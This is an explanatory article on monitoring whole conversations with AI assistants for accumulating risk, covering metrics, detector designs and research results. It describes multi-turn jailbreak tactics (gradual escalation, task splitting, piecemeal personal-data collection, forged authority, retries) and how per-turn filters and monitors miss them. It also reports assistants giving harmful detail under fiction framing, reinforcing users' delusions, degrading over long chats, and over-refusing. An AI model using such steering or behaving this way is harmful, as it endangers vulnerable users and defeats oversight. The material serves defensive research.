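# Tracking risk across a whole conversation with an AI assistant

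## What session-level risk is and why checking one message at a time misses it

A session is one continuous conversation with an AI assistant, from its first message to its last. Session-level risk is the risk of that conversation as a whole, as distinct from the risk of any single message in it. Companies that run assistants usually use automatic filters, many of which judge one turn at a time, meaning one user message and the assistant's reply. Such a filter works when the danger is in one message, for instance when somebody asks outright for help with a crime. It fails when several acceptable turns add up to something it would have stopped in a single turn.

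A user asks a company's internal assistant which team a named employee works in, and the assistant answers from the staff directory. The user then asks which office that team uses, on which days the team comes in, and when people there tend to leave in the evening. New colleagues ask each of these questions every week, but together the four answers would let a stranger work out where and when to find that employee. A filter that scores each turn from 0 to 1 and blocks at 0.5 might give these turns 0.05, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.20 (numbers invented for illustration) and let all four through. The problem is hard partly because the user may only want to arrange a lunch.

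The harm in this example comes from the replies taken together, but history can also change the meaning of a single request. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes requests that look ordinary by themselves but read very differently after earlier signs of distress. *Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (2026) sorts such effects into ten mechanisms and covers them with 100 four-turn test conversations, in which the last request can't be assessed without the turns before it. In some, a later pronoun refers back to something risky. In others, a fact about consent, authority or health changes and invalidates an earlier judgement, or pressure within a relationship builds from turn to turn.

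### How the history reaches the assistant and its filters

A language model typically keeps no memory between requests. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a developer guide for Claude models, describes the interface as stateless, meaning that the application sends the full conversation again with each new message. (A beta feature called message threads is an exception, keeping the conversation on Anthropic's side for at most an hour after its last use.) The application's operator therefore already handles everything needed to judge the session. The interface also lets the application insert assistant messages that Claude never wrote, which is a good reason to give a monitor the operator's own record rather than a history that a user's device could have altered.

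A guardrail is a check outside the assistant's own model that can flag, block or change a message or reply. Many guardrails are language models trained to classify text. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) presents a family of these models, which label user prompts and model responses as safe, controversial or unsafe.

A stateless check is a guardrail that judges the current turn without using earlier ones. A session monitor uses the history of the session to judge its present risk. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) describes a session layer that gives a running score, mild notices and optional audit logs, whereas a turn-level filter allows or denies. The session layer is intended to run alongside the ordinary filters. *HRGuard* (2026), a monitor for relationship manipulation, combines both kinds of judgement. It intervenes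 when the current turn scores high, when a slowly fading session total gets high, or when any of a set of especially serious patterns appears.

Whether a check is stateless often depends on a setting. In AWS's *Include a guardrail with the Converse API*, the guardrail assesses every message in a request unless the developer marks specific content for it to assess, and the page's example marks only the most recent message. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building AI agents, has an option that automatically limits the check to the latest message. The stated benefits are lower cost and better performance. Sometimes the restriction looks like an oversight. *Guardrail plugins only evaluate the last message*, an issue report for the Drupal web publishing system, describes two plugins that receive the full chat history but inspect only the final message.

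### The formal definition

Mishra and colleagues call the phenomenon conversational risk accumulation. A session shows it when three conditions hold together:

1. $y(S) = 1$
2. $\max_i g(t_i) < \tau$
3. There is a function $G$ for which $\max_i G(t_i \mid S_{1 \ldots i-1}) \geq \theta$

Here $S$ is the session, a series of $n$ turns from $t_1$ to $t_n$. Each turn $t_i$ consists of the user's message $u_i$ and the assistant's reply $r_i$. The label $y(S)$ is 1 if the session as a whole violates a chosen policy and 0 otherwise. The turn score $g(t_i)$ lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on the current turn. The turn threshold $\tau$ is the score at which the ordinary filter would act. The function $G$ also scores turn $i$, but it takes into account all the earlier turns, $S_{1 \ldots i-1}$. The session threshold is $\theta$. In both cases, $\max_i$ gives the highest score of any turn.

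In the office assistant example, $y(S)$ is 1 if company policy forbids compiling a person's whereabouts. The highest turn score is 0.20, well under $\tau = 0.5$. A simple $G$ could rise with the number of facts disclosed about the same person, say from 0.05 to 0.20, then 0.45, then 0.80. With $\theta$ at 0.6, the alarm would come at the fourth turn.

The definition is relative to a particular filter, so a better $g$ or a lower $\tau$ takes some sessions out of the class even though their text hasn't changed. It also has no term for the user's intention, so it covers both a user who deliberately splits up a forbidden request and one who creates the same kind of risk by accident. The abstract of the first version of *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, a preprint that appeared in April 2026 without peer review, explicitly counts incidental patterns along with adversarial ones.

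The third condition is weak as it stands, because a useless function that returned 1 for every turn of every session would satisfy it. The condition is useful only if $G$ must also stay below $\theta$ on harmless sessions. Mishra and colleagues require this in their experiments, where each harmful session is paired with a harmless one on the same topic and of the same length.

### Measuring a monitor

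The usual measures all come from counting which sessions a monitor flags. The counts below are invented, with one harmful session for every hundred harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful sessions | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless sessions | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Recall is the share of harmful sessions that the monitor flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless sessions that it flags, here 200 of 10,000, or 2%. Precision is the share of flagged sessions that are harmful, here 80 of 280, or about 29%.

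Precision depends heavily on how rare harm is. If the same monitor checked 100 harmful and 100 harmless sessions, it would flag 80 of the harmful ones and 2 of the harmless ones, and its precision would be 98%. Test sets often have this kind of even split. Mishra and colleagues, for example, built their first benchmark from 600 harmful and 600 harmless sessions. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026), on attacks spread over several conversations, uses a mix closer to ordinary traffic, with 272 harmful conversations and 27,200 harmless ones. Its monitor reached 65.8% recall at a false positive rate of 1.47%. If both rates are per conversation, that means about 400 false alarms and 179 correct ones.

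A false positive rate can also be too high for any use. *MultiTurnPSB* (2026), a study of medical assistants, tested two general-purpose models as safety classifiers on 100 harmless single prompts. One flagged 16 and the other flagged 45. Even at the lower rate, the classifier would flag about one in six legitimate questions from patients.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful session scores above a randomly chosen harmless one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ordering. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so it is convenient for comparing methods but a poor guide to deploying one. OpenAI's *Jailbreak Detection*, the documentation of a guardrail against attempts to bypass safety rules, reports an AUROC of 0.928 with the default model but a recall of 0.000 at a false positive rate of 1%. A monitor can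 order most pairs of sessions correctly and still give a few per cent of harmless sessions its highest scores, so a threshold strict enough to exclude those sessions also misses the harmful ones.

Detection delay is the number of turns between the start of the drift and the alarm. A monitor can have perfect recall and still prevent no harm if it flags each harmful session only after the assistant's last answer. Papers call this delay "time-to-detect" but measure it differently. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* counts the attacker turns before a flag, so lower is better. Mishra and colleagues report the turns remaining when the score crosses the threshold, so a higher number means an earlier alarm.

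### How much the history adds

A classifier that does well on opening messages can do much worse on later ones. In *MultiTurnPSB*, one classifier's accuracy fell from 95.5% at the first turn to 48.5% at the fourth.

In the cleanest comparison, *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) ran one detector twice over the same recorded conversations, first on each user message alone and then on all the user's messages so far. A flag at any turn counted as a flag for the conversation. With the history, the share of harmful conversations that the detector missed fell from 6.34% to 4.23%, and the false positive rate fell from 51.22% to 21.95%. Most of the benefit went to harmless users, whose odd-looking messages often make sense in context. A false positive rate of 22% is still far too high for deployment. A simpler classifier in the same experiment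 flagged every conversation, with or without the history.

Flagging a conversation whenever any one of its turns is flagged does not make up for the context missing from single-turn checks. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (2026) tested this rule on about 14,000 conversations and obtained 47.1% recall at a false positive rate of 5.8%. The paper's own model, which processes the conversation as a whole, reached 92.1% recall at a false positive rate of 2.8%.

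The most lopsided result comes from *NEXUS* (2026), a monitor for assistants that use tools. In one of its test sessions, the assistant reads a sensitive file, summarises it, and sends the contents to an outside address. The last step is a plain network request, which breaks no rule unless the monitor remembers the file. The monitor missed every critical turn in the test set without session memory and caught every one with it. No single step in those sessions contained the full unsafe pattern, so a check without memory was almost certain to score zero, and the figures are little evidence of how often such misses happen in real use.

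### Guardrails that already receive the whole conversation

Several current guardrails take earlier turns as input, though guardrails are commonly said to ignore conversation history. *DeepContext* (2026) comes close to saying this when it describes leading guardrail models as effective on single interactions but unable to connect early turns with later ones. That description is out of date about what goes into the models. Qwen3Guard takes the dialogue as context, although its verdict concerns the latest query or reply. OpenAI's jailbreak guardrail uses the last ten turns by default and is stateless only if a developer sets that number to 1. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), from Anthropic, evaluates each part of a reply within its full conversational context.

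Detection therefore depends on how well a guardrail uses the history it receives. Mishra and colleagues gave full transcripts to two guardrail models, Meta's Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard. Both separated harmful from harmless sessions almost perfectly on artificial conversations. On attacks written by people, Qwen3Guard kept an AUROC of 0.997, while Llama Guard 3 dropped to 0.695. Instructions may matter too. *TRACE* (2026) adapted Llama Guard 3 to whole conversations by telling it to consider how the requests evolve and where they lead.

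Guardrails also miss more harmful content as the text gets longer. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) placed short passages in neutral encyclopaedia text and extended the whole from about 250 words to about 32,000. Across 15 guardrail configurations, recall on harmful passages fell by 50 percentage points on average, and seven of the 15 had lost more than half of their recall by about 4,000 words. When the added text consisted of copies of the harmful passage instead, recall fell by only 18 points, so most of the loss came from dilution by harmless text. The test used encyclopaedia text rather than chats, but a long session in which three turns out of sixty matter presents a similar problem.

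### The safety profile and the order of the work

An alarm has no effect until something about the assistant changes. The safety profile is the set of instructions, model, filters and tool permissions in force at a given moment. The instructions are the operator's standing directions to the model. Anthropic now lets developers using its recent models add instructions partway through a conversation, with the same authority as those given at the start. The operator can also switch to a more cautious model or tighten the filters. Tool permissions, which determine the files and outside services the assistant may use, need separate attention because a text filter may not cover tool use. The AWS guardrail, for example, does not evaluate what the model sends to a tool or what the tool returns.

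To build a session monitor, the designer first identifies how people steer a conversation toward a harmful request and how conversations drift there unintentionally. These patterns determine what to measure at each turn. A formula or a trained model then combines the measurements into a session score, the practical counterpart of $G$. Next, the designer sets the threshold $\theta$, which fixes how many false alarms to accept for a given recall, and decides how the safety profile changes when the score crosses it. The designer also decides whether to keep any of this information after the session ends. Finally, the designer tests the monitor on sessions that weren't used in the design, with a realistic proportion of harmless ones.

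## Recognising deliberate steering toward a harmful request

A multi-turn jailbreak is a deliberate attempt to get forbidden help by spreading the effort over several turns. *SoK* (Li, Wulianghai and colleagues, 2026) reviews the literature up to August 2026 and groups the 45 published methods it counted by where the attacker does the planning. Some attackers plan the wording of the dialogue, while others keep revising a strategy as the model responds. Attackers can also explore several continuations of the same conversation, or divide the work among separate sessions and combine the answers. One method can use several of these approaches.

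None of this planning is visible to a monitor, so its designer needs to know what each type of steering looks like in a transcript. Mishra and colleagues distinguish several overlapping types from the defender's point of view. Simply repeating a refused request also counts as steering.

### What each pattern leaves in the transcript

In gradual escalation, the user opens with a harmless question on a related subject and asks for a little more each time. The best-known method is Crescendo, which Russinovich, Salem and Eldan introduced in *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (2024). Each request builds on the assistant's previous reply, so the user hardly has to mention the goal. The paper compares this to the foot-in-the-door tactic from psychology, in which people who agree to a small request become more likely to agree to a larger one. In the transcript, the subject moves toward something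 the policy forbids, the replies become more specific, and the user keeps referring to what the assistant has said. A monitor that reads only the user's messages misses much of this pattern.

When a user splits a forbidden task into innocent parts, the questions may not become more alarming as the conversation goes on. Each question is narrow and each answer is acceptable, so the monitor has to assess what someone could do with all the replies so far taken together. This pattern is easy to confuse with ordinary study, because a student working through a textbook chapter also asks a series of narrow technical questions.

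Collecting personal facts piece by piece works the same way, as in the office assistant example. The same person or asset comes up repeatedly in the transcript, each time with a new attribute. Counting names is a poor way to detect this pattern. In the test data of Mishra and colleagues, harmless sessions about historical figures such as Marie Curie could contain more recognisable names and places than harmful sessions about fictional targets, so a higher count could point to the harmless session.

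Some users keep pressing after a refusal by presenting the request again as hypothetical or as research, and by building on any partial answer. The clearest evidence of this is in the assistant's replies, which go from refusal to partial help and then to usable detail. The monitor needs a record of earlier refusals to detect the change, because the latest request may look no worse than the one before.

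A user can plant misleading material early in a conversation, such as a false company policy, a forged record or a claim that an administrator has given permission. The transcript then contains a user message that reads like a rule or an official document, and a later request that depends on it. In *APort Vault* (2026), a test of AI agents that authorise payments, attackers using forged receipts and similar material obtained a forbidden transfer in 1 of 2,184 single-turn attempts and 112 of 2,183 multi-turn attempts. Extra turns helped much less when attackers merely claimed authority, which succeeded in 5 of 18,885 single-turn attempts and 13 of 17,666 multi-turn attempts. A monitor can catch such forgeries if it can identify who wrote each piece of text and compare the user's claims with the operator's records.

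Repetition is the simplest pattern. The user sends a refused request again, perhaps slightly reworded, until the assistant answers it. The transcript shows a run of similar messages, each followed by a refusal. But if the application lets users return to an earlier point and continue from there, the new history no longer contains the failed attempts. Automated attacks can also backtrack in this way. The version of Crescendo in *PsychoPass* (2026) could do so up to twice per conversation to get around a refusal. The monitor therefore needs the operator's log of every attempt, including those the user abandoned.

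### Escalation or retrying

Researchers disagree about why attacks work better over several turns than in one. Crescendo and its successors credit the gradual build-up, in which earlier answers make a later request seem like a natural next step. The alternative is that a long conversation simply gives the attacker more attempts.

Early success rates don't settle how much gradual escalation itself helps an attack succeed. In 2024, *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* reported that people using several turns succeeded more than 70% of the time against defences that automated single-turn attacks beat less than 10% of the time. The two groups of attacks differed in both the attacker and the number of turns, and people may be better attackers than programs however many turns they use. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*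 (2025) tested a model with circuit breakers, a defence that disrupts the internal activity associated with harmful output. Automated Crescendo attacks still succeeded in 54.2% of cases, according to a scoring model that was sometimes wrong. Each attack could use up to ten turns and backtrack up to ten times, so the result reflects both escalation and repeated retrying.

Yang and co-authors argued for the simpler explanation in *Multi-Turn Jailbreaks Are Simpler Than They Seem* (2025). As Corll (2026), in *Peak + Accumulation*, summarises their result, multi-turn jailbreaks are about as effective as repeating a single-turn attack, and success after $k$ attempts follows the curve

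$$S(k) = A - B e^{-ck}$$

Here $A$ is the ceiling on the success rate, $B$ determines how far below it the curve starts, and $c$ determines how quickly the curve approaches it. With invented values of 0.8 for both $A$ and $B$ and 0.3 for $c$, the attacker would succeed 21% of the time with one attempt, 62% with five, 76% with ten and 80% with twenty.

Retrying produces this shape. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is $1 - (1-p)^k$, which is the same curve with $A = B = 1$ and $c = -\ln(1-p)$. A ceiling below 1 suggests that some requests fail no matter how often the attacker tries. The shape alone is weak evidence for the retrying explanation, though, because success at escalation would also rise and level off as attackers got more attempts. The comparison with repeated single-turn attacks is stronger evidence.

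Li and colleagues tested the two explanations against each other on four older models. They made each harmful request directly, then repeated it with minor rewording after refusals, and finally escalated gradually towards it in a conversation of similar length. Direct requests succeeded in 5% to 43% of cases, depending on the model, repetition in 9% to 45%, and escalation in 44% to 96%. On GPT-4o, the rates were 12%, 18% and 71%.

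This is good evidence that escalation works better than repeating a request. It is weaker evidence against Yang and co-authors, who compared multi-turn attacks with repeated single-turn attacks. A prompt written to get past a refusal probably has a better chance on each attempt than a reworded plain request. An earlier refusal in the same conversation may also make the next refusal more likely, which wouldn't happen if the attacker started a new conversation.

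In a second experiment, Li and colleagues varied the order of the preparatory questions but kept their number the same. On Llama 3, the attack succeeded 82% of the time when the questions became steadily more harmful, 46% when they stayed mild and 48% when the order was random. On two versions of Vicuna, an older open model, mild questions worked exactly as well as increasingly harmful ones, and random order worked much worse. The effect of order seems to differ between models, so a single general explanation is unlikely.

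### Separating the method from the search budget

Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, addressed the dispute by running five published attacks under common conditions, using 159 harmful requests. The large budget kept each attack's original settings and allowed up to 50 messages to be exchanged with the target. The small budget allowed at most ten, with no more than three retries per turn and no restarts. They also checked how much the results depended on the judge, the model that decides whether an attack has succeeded. The table gives success rates against GPT-5, a model from 2025.

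| Attack | Large budget, original judge | Small budget, original judge | Small budget, three judges agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 24.8% | 18.3% |
| Chain of Attack | 81.1% | 45.9% | 11.3% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 15.1% | 10.7% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 71.1% | 65.4% | 7.6% |
| X-Teaming | 56.6% | 31.8% | 25.2% |

When the budget shrank, Crescendo's success rate changed by at most five points across the four target models, while Chain of Attack, ActorBreaker and X-Teaming lost between 12 and 36 points. These three rely on backtracking repeatedly, switching to a new approach or restarting with another strategy. Much of their apparent strength therefore came from retrying, which explains little of Crescendo's success.

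The judge mattered even more for some methods. With the large budget, Foot-in-the-Door's success against GPT-4o fell from 86.8% to 17.6% when all three judges had to agree. Li and colleagues compared the same style of attack with repetition, so the size of the gap they found may also depend on how strictly they judged success.

Zhang and colleagues also swapped parts between attacks, and success fell most when they replaced Crescendo's way of writing the next message. Crescendo and X-Teaming, the two strongest methods under the strict conditions, both write each message in response to the model's latest reply. These findings support the view that the content of the conversation matters. But rerunning the whole attack also helped. Crescendo reached a high success rate within the first few runs, while X-Teaming improved more slowly as it tried further strategies, and both ended at about the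 same level.

*MT-JailBench* can't rule out Yang and co-authors' explanation, because even its small budget includes retries and its main comparison has no repeated single-turn attack. The balance between escalation and retrying probably also varies with the task. In *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2025), whether several turns did better than one depended on the task and the model, although later turns always exposed some new failures. In *APort Vault*, almost all the advantage of several turns came from forged receipts. Designers of monitors should assume that attackers both escalate and retry, often in the same conversation.

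### Results on current models

Anthropic's July 2026 *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 includes tests in which a simulated user gradually steers the model toward a harmful outcome. Policy experts specify the user's persona, aims and tactics, and another Claude model writes the user's messages. A conversation passes only if the tested model behaves appropriately throughout.

In the child safety tests, Opus 5 responded harmlessly to 100% of harmful single-turn requests but behaved appropriately in 86% (±4 points) of multi-turn conversations. Those figures are for the model accessed through the API without added instructions. Four other recent Claude models scored 88% or 89% on the multi-turn test. With the instructions that Anthropic uses in its consumer product, Opus 5 scored 99%.

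The single-turn test measures whether the reply helped with the harm, while the multi-turn test applies a rubric to the whole conversation, so the remaining 14% isn't an attack success rate and is only roughly comparable with the single-turn results. A model also has more chances to fail in a longer conversation. If it failed independently on 1.5% of its replies, about 14% of ten-reply conversations would contain a failure. Given the perfect single-turn score, these extra chances probably don't explain the whole gap, unless the multi-turn rubric is much stricter.

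The gap was larger for suicide and self-harm, where Opus 5 scored 99.28% on single-turn requests and 69% (with a margin of 9 points) on multi-turn conversations. Many of the problems Anthropic describes in this area concern the quality of support, such as long-winded replies or speculation about diagnoses. These problems are reasons to monitor vulnerable users' sessions, but they provide little evidence about deliberate steering.

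The reviewers noted that, across several policy areas, failures were concentrated in requests that the user presented as a mock-up, fiction or role-play. In one kind of child safety conversation, the model accepted a request as prevention work and gave detailed research about offenders' methods, then refused when later turns made the bad intent clearer. A monitor that waited for equally clear evidence would also raise an alarm only after the model had given the detailed answer.

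Even many retries can achieve very little when a model's other safeguards are active. The multi-turn tests above left out production safeguards such as real-time monitoring. In separate tests of Opus 5's cybersecurity safeguards, an automated attacker run by the security company Gray Swan completed no tasks, with 150 attempts at each. Human testers at Trajectory Labs completed one task in roughly 100 hours. These results come from a small set of example tasks, and Anthropic commissioned the testing.

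Newer models have not clearly improved on multi-turn tests. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude Mythos 5.1 performed about as well over several turns as its predecessor, Mythos 5. Mythos 5.1 responded badly to harmful single-turn requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models did.

### Trend detectors and retry counters

The dispute matters for monitoring because the two mechanisms require different detectors. Detecting escalation requires a trend detector, which looks for turn scores that rise over the conversation, while detecting retries requires a counter of similar or refused requests. Corll implements both in a filter between an application and the language model. The filter uses text patterns instead of a model of its own.

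Corll's trend detector triggers when scores rise strictly across at least three consecutive turns, so it can only work if the turn scores respond to the escalation. Corll's filter detected none of the attacks in two collections of conversations in innocuous language, one of them in the style of Crescendo. Its patterns matched suspicious phrases, and these conversations contained none, so there were no scores from which to form a trend.

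Requiring each score to be higher than the last is also fragile. Scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.5 would not trigger the rule, although the last is five times the first. Li and colleagues found that, on some models, escalating with a pause could work as well as escalating steadily, or better. Comparing recent turns with the start of the session would catch escalation despite such pauses, but it would also raise more false alarms when a harmless user changes the subject.

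To detect retries, Corll splits each user message into overlapping groups of three words and compares it with the next message. The similarity is the number of groups the two messages share, divided by the number of different groups across both. For example, "please show me the home address of the branch manager" and the same sentence with "regional" in place of "branch" have eight groups each. They share six of the ten different groups, so their similarity is 0.6. Corll's counter triggers when at least three consecutive pairs exceed 0.5. It ignores messages of fewer than 20 tokens (words or parts of words), so it would skip these two examples.

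If the user instead asks "where does the person who runs the branch live", the similarity to the original request drops to zero. A comparison of meaning would catch this rewording. Counting refusals would also catch it without comparing the requests, provided the assistant refuses each time.

A refusal is stronger evidence of bad intent when the assistant rarely refuses harmless requests. Opus 5, without added instructions, refused only 0.09% of the harmless but sensitive requests in Anthropic's single-turn tests. Two refusals in one session are weaker evidence than that rate suggests, because they are not independent. A nurse whose legitimate question about an overdose is mistakenly refused will probably rephrase it, and the model may make the same mistake again. The refusal counter should therefore give less weight to several refusals of one question than to refusals of several different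 harmful requests.

Both detectors can miss a user who splits a task across several requests or collects personal facts, because the scores may not rise and the assistant may not refuse anything. To catch these patterns, the monitor has to keep a record of what the assistant has disclosed and check each new answer against it.

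## Recognising drift that nobody intends

A conversation can also become dangerous when the user isn't seeking forbidden help. A user who is upset, mistaken or just curious may never escalate a request or repeat a refused one, so the detectors described above can miss the danger.

### How ordinary conversations turn dangerous

Growing distress often shows in remarks that have little to do with the request. Suppose a user asks for help with a cover letter for a job, mentions a few turns later that they have hardly slept, and then writes that there is no point in applying anywhere. No policy forbids any of this, and the assistant may go on improving the letter. A monitor that scores only what the user asks for will miss the growing distress.

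An assistant can also keep confirming an unfounded belief. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) gives the example of a user who has not slept for two nights, feels invincible, and enthusiastically tells the model they can drive around the clock. The company acknowledged that ChatGPT might not recognise the danger and could subtly reinforce the belief by showing curiosity. In such a transcript, the belief becomes more elaborate and the assistant agrees more firmly, although the user has offered no new evidence.

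Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports a far more serious allegation. A federal lawsuit claims that, before a man killed his mother and himself in August 2025, ChatGPT confirmed his belief that she was spying on him. In April 2026 the judge let the suit continue alongside a related one in a state court, but didn't decide whether the claims are true.

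Harmful drift can also begin with a hobby or reading. The parents of a 15-year-old Lebanese boy who died by suicide in April 2026 say that his trouble began with an interest in Stoic philosophy. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports that he first asked ChatGPT whether Stoicism was a cult. The parents allege that over the next three months it steered him toward nihilism and presented suicide in a harmful way. His father told KQED (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*, 2026) that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. These are the family's claims in a lawsuit, not findings. If they are accurate, a filter for alarming words would have found little to flag for much of that time.

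The danger of health advice can depend on who is asking. Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, describe Tessa, a chatbot that the National Eating Disorders Association withdrew after users reported that it advised them to restrict calories and weigh themselves often. Many people get such advice without harm, but Tessa's users were recovering from eating disorders. Tessa also followed fixed rules, so its advice can't have resulted from safety training weakening during a long conversation.

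### Changes in the user and changes in the assistant

The Tessa case helps to separate two changes that look alike in a transcript. In one, the user's situation changes or comes to light, so an answer that seemed fine at the start is now harmful. In the other, the assistant's behaviour changes, so late in the session it gives an answer it would have refused at the start.

Researchers can isolate changes in the assistant by sending it the same request after conversations of different lengths and comparing the replies. To isolate changes in the user, they can hold the reply fixed and check whether it still suits the user, given everything the user has disclosed.

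An operator needs to know whether the user's situation has changed or the assistant has become less careful, because the remedies differ. If the user's situation has changed, the assistant needs to take the new facts into account, and a fresh conversation would make matters worse by removing them. If the assistant has become less careful, a fresh conversation or a repeated instruction might restore its earlier behaviour.

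The two changes can also reinforce each other. An assistant that agrees with a false belief may make the user more certain of it, and the user's next message then gives the assistant more to agree with.

### OpenAI's statement of August 2025 and the lawsuits

The best-known claim that assistants become less careful during long conversations comes from ChatGPT's developer, OpenAI. Its statement of 26 August 2025 said that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". In the company's example, the assistant rightly refers a user to a hotline at the first mention of suicidal intent, but much later in the same exchange it could give a reply that the safeguards are meant to prevent.

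OpenAI has far better access to real conversations than outside researchers, so the admission carries some weight. But the statement gives no figures for how often this happens or after how many messages. It also describes a separate fault, in which the classifiers that block harmful content underestimated its severity. That fault could also cause failures in short conversations.

Edwards (2025), in *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is "helping people when they need it most"*, connects OpenAI's statement with a lawsuit by Matt and Maria Raine, whose 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide that April after extensive interactions with ChatGPT. OpenAI released the statement shortly after news of the suit, but referred only to "recent heartbreaking cases" and did not mention the suit.

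The Raines allege that ChatGPT encouraged their son to take his own life. OpenAI denies this. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* reports that the company attributes the harm at least partly to his misuse of the product. OpenAI's general admission about long conversations doesn't establish what went wrong in their son's conversations, if anything did.

On 3 February 2026, the order in the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) grouped the case with 11 others for joint handling and paused them all until a trial judge took over. OpenAI supported this and Matthew Raine opposed it. The order is procedural and makes no finding about what caused any of the deaths or injuries.

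By 1 December 2026 the group had grown to 33 lawsuits before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). A central question is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI argues that it is a service, which would shield the company from the stricter standards of product liability law.

OpenAI has since reported improvement, claiming that an updated GPT-5 was over 95% reliable even in longer, more challenging conversations (The Decoder, *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*). The meaning of that figure depends on what OpenAI counted as reliable. In May 2026 the company announced further updates for recognising risk that emerges over time.

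### What happens to safety as conversations get longer

Two experiments with very long conversations had different results. Salmani and Lewis had a language model play a user who keeps pursuing a harmful aim, while another copy of the same model played the assistant. They used three open models and two opening requests, one for specialised medical advice and one about building weapons. Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier, labelled each reply as safe or unsafe.

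For the short conversations, the researchers generated two versions of every message on both sides and followed every branch up to the assistant's sixth reply. For the long ones, they sampled 2,500 single conversations for each combination of model and request and continued each one to the 51st reply. The table shows the share of replies that the classifier labelled safe at each point.

| Model | Request | First reply | Sixth reply | 51st reply |
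|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

Most of the fall came early. Extra chances to fail can't explain it, because each figure covers only the replies at one point.

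The study contains 15,000 long conversations, but all of them grew from two opening requests, so the results are weak evidence about other subjects. The three models are fairly small, and a single automated judge labelled everything. Most importantly, the simulated user applied deliberate pressure, so the study is a contrast case for unintended drift.

Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, used harmless histories instead. They had seven models play fictional characters, such as the computer HAL 9000, in dialogues of more than 100 rounds. Some dialogues were interviews with the character, while others were made up of everyday requests, such as for recipes and travel plans. The researchers cut each dialogue at ten points, from no history to the full length, and added the same test questions at each point. Some questions were unsafe and others only sounded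 unsafe, such as how to "kill" a Python script.

The models playing characters refused more of the unsafe questions as the conversation history grew. They started out less safe than the same models without a character, but that difference gradually shrank. In the interview dialogues they also refused more of the harmless questions, so part of the change was overcaution. An automated judge scored these answers too, though it agreed reasonably well with a human rater on a sample.

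So length alone doesn't reliably make an assistant less safe. The content of the history seems to matter more, since it contained a harmful aim in one study and small talk and recipes in the other. Neither study tested unintended drift, which falls somewhere between the two. In those conversations no one is pressing for a forbidden answer, but the history contains despair, a false belief or a worrying health problem.

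Some evidence suggests that models can fail vulnerable users without a very long conversation. Straight Arrow News' *Why some chatbots keep talking when they've stopped making sense* describes research from January 2026 in which models talking to people with apparent symptoms of mental illness failed 88% of the time, after about nine turns on average. However, the definition of failure was broad and included reassurances such as "I'll always be here", which many people would not call dangerous.

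### The assistant's own earlier replies

One proposed reason for a decline is that the model bases each reply on the whole conversation, including its own earlier replies. After a partial concession, a further concession fits the conversation better than a sudden refusal does.

Salmani and Lewis found that, over time, the classifier labelled more of the simulated user's messages as safe, while the assistant's replies kept getting worse. This suggests that the assistant was reacting to more than the latest message. Otherwise, its replies should have improved as the messages became milder.

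A simple calculation shows how much this mechanism could explain. Suppose that at every point in the conversation, 16% of safe replies lead to an unsafe one next, and 6% of unsafe replies lead to a safe one. If $s_n$ is the share of safe replies at reply $n$, then

$$s_{n+1} = 0.84\,s_n + 0.06\,(1 - s_n)$$

Starting from 90%, the formula predicts that the share falls to 45% at the sixth reply and levels off at about 27%. GPT-OSS-20B's measured figures on the medical request were 46% and 28%. A formula with two adjustable rates can easily match two figures, so the match doesn't prove the formula is right. But it does show that such a curve can arise if one unsafe reply makes the next more likely, even if the assistant doesn't grow steadily weaker as the conversation gets longer. In that case, the first unsafe reply is the most important one for a monitor to catch.

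Salmani and Lewis acknowledge another possible explanation for the mild messages. The classifier may rate a short follow-up such as "and the next step?" as safe even though it still serves the harmful aim. The assistant would then be answering a harmful request that is worded harmlessly, and its own earlier replies might matter much less.

A better experiment would keep the user's messages the same and replace the assistant's earlier concessions with refusals. Salmani and Lewis didn't run one.

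### Early instructions and short training examples

Another proposed reason is that the operator's instructions come at the start of the conversation and lose influence as more text follows. Some applications also summarise the older parts of long conversations to save space. In an interview with Straight Arrow News, Jordan Gąsior-Kavishe of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US policy organisation, questioned which facts end up in such a summary. The summary could omit an important warning.

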